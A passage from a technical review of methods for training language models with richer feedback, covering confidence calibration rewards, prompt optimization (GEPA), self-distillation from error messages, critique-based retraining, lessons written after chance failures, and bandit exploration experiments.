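After training with the right-or-wrong reward, the calibration error on HotpotQA equals the share of wrong answers, as it would if the model gave every answer a confidence near 100%. Adding the Brier term almost eliminated this error with little loss of accuracy. On the other datasets, the calibration error was still 0.21, only slightly lower than the separate model's.

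### Later work on calibrated confidence

A single right or wrong answer is a noisy guide to how confident a model should have been. In *Confidence Before Answering*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) have the model state its confidence first, then compare that confidence with the share of correct answers in a group of attempts. They reward the confidence and the answer separately, so the model cannot improve its calibration by answering badly. The calibration error of a 3-billion-parameter model fell from 0.54 to 0.09 on mathematics. This averaging doesn't help with one-off events such as elections, because every sampled forecast is scored against the same single outcome.

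*From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (Jenane, Walha and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates a target from how much a model's sampled answers vary, adjusted to match how often such answers are wrong. On trivia questions, training toward this target gave a calibration error of 7.2%, against 15.7% for a Brier reward. On grade-school mathematics, which neither model had trained on, the errors were 3.2% and 33.3%. The comparison may be unfair to the Brier reward. All the confidence statements in a group concerned one fixed answer, so if the training program divided by the group's standard deviation, it would have encouraged overconfidence.

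Reinforcement learning has few chances to reward lower confidence if the model starts out almost always stating 95%. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) addresses this by first training the model on examples that cover the whole range of confidence. This improved calibration with all five reinforcement learning methods tested, without reducing accuracy.

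Training on forecasting may also improve calibration on questions that have fixed answers. *OpenForecaster* reports that training its models to predict news events also improved their calibration on general knowledge and science questions.

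## Giving language models more than a score

A score shows how good an answer or forecast was, but not what to change. People who received task information usually improved more than people who saw only outcomes, so language models might also learn better if they receive more than a score. Developers have tried three kinds of extra information.

| Extra information | Example | What it describes |
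|---|---|---|
| Written critique | "Division by zero on line 73" | One response |
| Scores for intermediate steps | 0.9 for step two, 0.1 for step three | One response |
| Task statistics | Tool A worked in 216 of its last 240 runs | The task |

Only task statistics match what psychologists call task information. Critiques and step scores are closer to error feedback, because they describe a single response and their source must already be able to recognize a mistake.

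### Rewriting prompts from written records

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, leave a model's parameters alone and improve the instructions in its prompts. Their program repeats the first four of these steps until its budget runs out:

1. It runs the current prompts on three training tasks and records the model's reasoning, any tool calls, the scores and written feedback from the evaluator.
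2. A language model reads this record, works out which instructions led to success or failure, and rewrites one prompt.
3. The program runs the new version on the same three tasks and discards it unless the score improves.
4. It scores each surviving version on a larger validation set. The next version to revise comes from those that did best on at least one validation task, with preference for versions that did best on many.
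5. At the end, it returns the version with the highest average validation score.

The written feedback often contains facts that a score leaves out. On HotpotQA, for example, it lists the relevant documents the model has not yet found. The table shows test scores for Qwen3-8B.

| Task | Original prompts | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
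| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (protecting private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GEPA made between 1,839 and 7,051 attempts per task, compared with 24,000 for GRPO. Its largest gains came on the two tasks where the feedback listed missing documents. GRPO did better than GEPA on competition mathematics.

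Written feedback alone does not explain GEPA's lead. With GPT-4.1 Mini, Agrawal and colleagues gave largely the same feedback to two other prompt optimizers, Trace and TextGrad, which averaged 56.3 and 59.1. MIPROv2, which relies mainly on scores, reached 58.7, and GEPA reached 65.2. How GEPA chooses which prompt to revise also matters. On four tasks with Qwen3-8B, it gained 12.4 points, but only 6.1 when it always revised the prompt with the best average score.

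### Learning from error messages

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use written feedback to change the model itself. In their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), the model acts as its own teacher:

1. The model writes several answers to a question.
2. The program tests the answers and collects any error messages. If one answer succeeded, the program adds it to the feedback on the others.
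3. The same model rereads each original answer with the feedback in its prompt and recalculates the probability of every token, without writing anything new.
4. Training moves the model's ordinary probabilities toward the ones it gave after reading the feedback.

The advantage now differs from token to token:

advantage = log(probability with feedback / probability without feedback)

Suppose an error message lowers the probability of a faulty token from 60% to 6%. That token gets an advantage of −2.3, while a token whose probability stays the same gets zero. GRPO would give every token in the failed answer the same negative advantage, including correct ones.

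Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 131 programming contest problems. SDPO reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for GRPO without the division, and matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many answers. To find out why, they averaged SDPO's token advantages into one number per answer, as in GRPO. This version still beat GRPO, so the feedback itself helped, but separate advantages for each token helped more.

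The kind of feedback mattered too. After 60 steps, models reached 39.9% when trained with only error messages, 42.6% with only a successful answer, and 48.3% with both. The method also depends on the model's ability to interpret feedback. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, it did worse than GRPO, and Hübotter and colleagues warn that misleading feedback may prevent learning.

### Critiques and second attempts

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-GRPO*, have the model try again after reading a critique, then train it on both attempts.

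1. The model writes several answers, and each receives a reward and a critique.
2. If every answer is wrong, the model revises them using the critiques.
3. The program adds some of the revisions to the original group, choosing correct ones first, and subtracts the average reward of the combined group.
4. Training reinforces the better responses. It gives extra weight to tokens in the revisions that the model would otherwise have been unlikely to write.

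*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes a related method that also trains a model to produce its corrected second answer on the first try.

Zhang and colleagues compared three kinds of critique. The simplest only marked the answer as wrong, another added the correct answer, and the most detailed went through the solution step by step. They first tested these on problems that a trained Qwen2.5-7B had failed in all four attempts. The detailed critique helped far more than the correct answer did. With it, the model solved 55.4% of these problems, compared with 6.9% when it also saw the correct answer and 7.1% with the simplest critique.

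The differences after training were smaller. Average accuracy on eight sets of questions was 42.7% with the best score-only method, 44.6% with the simplest critique and 47.1% with the detailed one. Since the simplest critique adds no information to the score, almost half of the gain must have come from second attempts and other changes to training. When Zhang and colleagues added the components one at a time, language feedback raised accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, choosing better revisions by 0.7, and the extra weight on unlikely tokens by 3.1.

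GPT-4o wrote the detailed critiques, so some of the benefit might have come from its knowledge of mathematics. But a stronger critic was evidently not essential for Qwen3-8B, which reached 68.1% with its own critiques and 68.3% with GPT-4o's, compared with 63.8% for GRPO.

Scores for intermediate steps can locate a mistake without explaining it. Zhang and colleagues report that their method, which uses explanations, scored 84.2% on MATH-500 after training on 4,000 problems, while a method with step scores scored 81.4% after training on 46,000. They took the 81.4% figure from another paper, so this is weak evidence that explanations beat step scores. In a task with random outcomes, a step score could also help by removing some of the luck in any single result, if it estimates the average result of continuing from that step.

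### When there is no mistake to explain

These experiments used tasks with fixed answers, program tests or other set criteria. They show that models can learn more from each attempt, but they do not show that models can avoid being misled when outcomes depend partly on chance.

A calculation by Zhang and colleagues shows why critiques are so powerful in such tasks. If a solution has ten steps with five options each, there are about 9.8 million possible solutions. A critique that always identifies the first wrong step reduces the search to at most about 50 tries. This works only if a failure means that some step was wrong. When a sound decision fails by chance, there is no wrong step to find, and a critic that must name one will label a correct step as wrong. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) likewise assumes that an action always earns the same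 reward, although it states that its results can extend to random rewards.

Random outcomes would also interfere with how these programs select and use examples. Suppose GEPA revises a prompt and its true success rate falls from 70% to 60%. If outcomes are independent, the worse prompt would still score higher on three tasks 24% of the time. On a validation set of 45 tasks, the size Agrawal and colleagues used for AIME, it would score higher about 13% of the time, and on a set of 300 it would almost never do so.

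SDPO's prompt calls a successful answer a "correct solution", even if it succeeded by luck. If one response recommends a treatment that works 60% of the time and another recommends one that works 50%, the worse treatment will be the only success in 20% of such pairs. Hübotter and colleagues note that even in ordinary use, training with SDPO's advantages does not exactly follow the gradient of expected reward, unlike training with GRPO's advantages when they are not divided by the standard deviation of rewards. Training on more outcomes therefore might not correct the errors that luck introduces.

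### Lessons written after bad luck

Language model agents often keep written lessons from earlier tasks. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) tested two methods for doing this and found that performance fell by 4.5% when the tasks came in random order, instead of rising by the expected 1.5%. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) adds tool failures during training so that agents learn to reflect on noisy feedback. But neither paper isolates what happens when a good decision fails by chance.

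*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this with 11 current models and 256 invented jobs, such as sending invoices. Each job had two tools, one that had worked in 80–93% of past runs and another in 50–70%. A model read about a run in which the better tool had failed by chance, and wrote a lesson from it. A fresh session of the same model was then given the lesson, the failure and a log of 180 to 365 past runs for each tool, and chose which tool to use next.

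One failure should hardly matter compared with such a log. Yet the models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time when they saw the lesson, which contained no new evidence, and only 0.4% of the time when an irrelevant note replaced it.

Nakayashiki also tried two changes to the instructions for writing lessons. One added a note that a single outcome does not show whether a decision was sound. The other gave the same instructions after successes as after failures, and allowed the models to conclude that nothing needed to change. The table shows how often the models chose the worse tool after the chance failure.

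| Model | Standard lesson | Lesson with added note | Neutral instructions | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 models | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |

Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after reading the standard lesson. In one of its lessons, Claude Opus 5.5 called the failure "expected variance". Under the standard instructions, which came from an existing memory system, models were asked to give ways to recover from a failure. In the three harmful lessons that Nakayashiki prints, the model advised switching tools after an error, which is a reasonable backup plan, but the later session used it as the first choice in a new run. So a lesson could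 do harm even when the model had not invented a cause for the failure.

Half of the logs stated that failures were independent one-off events. The lesson's effect was about 4 percentage points with those logs and 18 with the others. The two halves also contained different jobs, so the statement may not explain all of the difference. Some of the switching in logs without the statement was reasonable, because a recent failure could mean that the tool had broken. Nakayashiki tested the new instructions only when nothing had changed, so they might make a model slower to notice a broken tool.

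The 0.4% figure suggests that models use task statistics well, and better than the people who kept abandoning a rule after learning that it was right 70% of the time. But every model in the experiment saw the log, so we can't tell how much worse their choices would have been without it.

### Summaries of past results

Bandit tasks are closer to the human experiments because the model must learn from chance outcomes as it goes. The player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown odds and sees only the result of each choice. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris et al., 2024) tested models with five buttons, one that gave a reward 60% of the time and four that gave one 40% of the time. The models saw their earlier results either as a list or as a summary of how often they had pressed each button and its average reward.

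The only tested combination of model and prompt that worked reliably on this task was GPT-4 with a summary, a hint to explore and a repeated request to reason step by step. The table shows how often GPT-4 went the entire second half of a 100-round game without pressing the best button.

| Prompt | Games |
|---|---|
| List of results | 5 of 10 |
| Summary | 6 of 10 |
| Summary, hint and one request to reason | 3 of 10 |
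| Summary, hint and repeated request to reason | 0 of 10 |

The summary did not help by itself. Krishnamurthy and colleagues compared the successful prompt with a version that used the list instead, in 40 games of 200 rounds each. In about 5 games with the list and 1 with the summary, GPT-4 never chose the best button in the second half. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in five, and the typical reward was somewhat higher with the list. The evidence that GPT-4 needed a summary is therefore weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. Larger samples would have been expensive, since 40 games already took 8,000 calls to the model.

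Newer models still have trouble exploring. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) found that models often settled early on a worse option when they weren't explicitly told to explore. *TextBandit* (2025) gave feedback only in words and prevented the models from reasoning first. Qwen3-4B chose the best option 89% of the time, but the larger Qwen3-8B chose it only 37.5% of the time. *DORA Explorer* (2026) still gives its models a summary of counts and averages in bandit tasks.

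Reasoning may now give language models some of the help that a summary gave GPT-4. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separated collecting evidence from using it. One of four buttons showed red 90% of the time and the others 50%. Players made between 2 and 15 presses, with some buttons unavailable on each turn, and then named the unusual button. The best possible strategy identifies it 67.8% of the time. People identified it about 61% of the time, and the best model, GPT-5 mini, did about as well.

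Guiomar and colleagues tested eight models with low and high reasoning effort. More reasoning reduced the losses from misusing evidence by 10.9 percentage points, but reduced the losses from choosing the wrong buttons to press by only 3.0 points. Some models with extended reasoning interpreted their evidence at least as well as people did, but every model was worse than people at collecting it. A summary of past results would not fix that weakness, because it can't include results from options the model never tried.

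A summary of results also differs from the task information in most human experiments. Psychologists who gave people the correct cue weights told them something they did not know. Counts and averages add no information to the list of results and only save the model some arithmetic. A test closer to the human experiments would give current models either outcomes alone or outcomes with the true odds, then see how they respond to an unlucky result.

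### Averaging instead of explaining

Nobody can supply the true odds in a new task because nobody knows them. The obvious substitute is to repeat the same action many times and use the average result as an estimated probability. Averaging does not require explaining any single outcome, so it gives no reason to invent a cause.

Estimating a success rate precisely takes many outcomes. If the true chance of success is 70%, the average of 21 outcomes has a standard error of 10 percentage points. Halving that error takes 84 outcomes, and reducing it to 1 point takes 2,100. The logs in Nakayashiki's experiment summarized between 360 and 730 runs per job. A company might have that many runs on file for sending invoices, but not for a new medical treatment.

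Collecting ten outcomes for one response reduces the noise as much as collecting one outcome for each of ten responses, but the ten responses also show the model more of what works. Repeating outcomes therefore makes most sense when outcomes are easier to obtain than responses, as in a fast simulation, or when the training method requires an estimated probability for each case.

Averages, like other summaries, are less useful when there are many kinds of cases. Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that if the best choice depends on the situation, a model may try each option only a few times in each situation, so each average covers very few outcomes. A particular election happens only once, so a developer must average over similar events, as Singh and colleagues did with football games. Deciding which events are similar enough requires some prior knowledge of the task.
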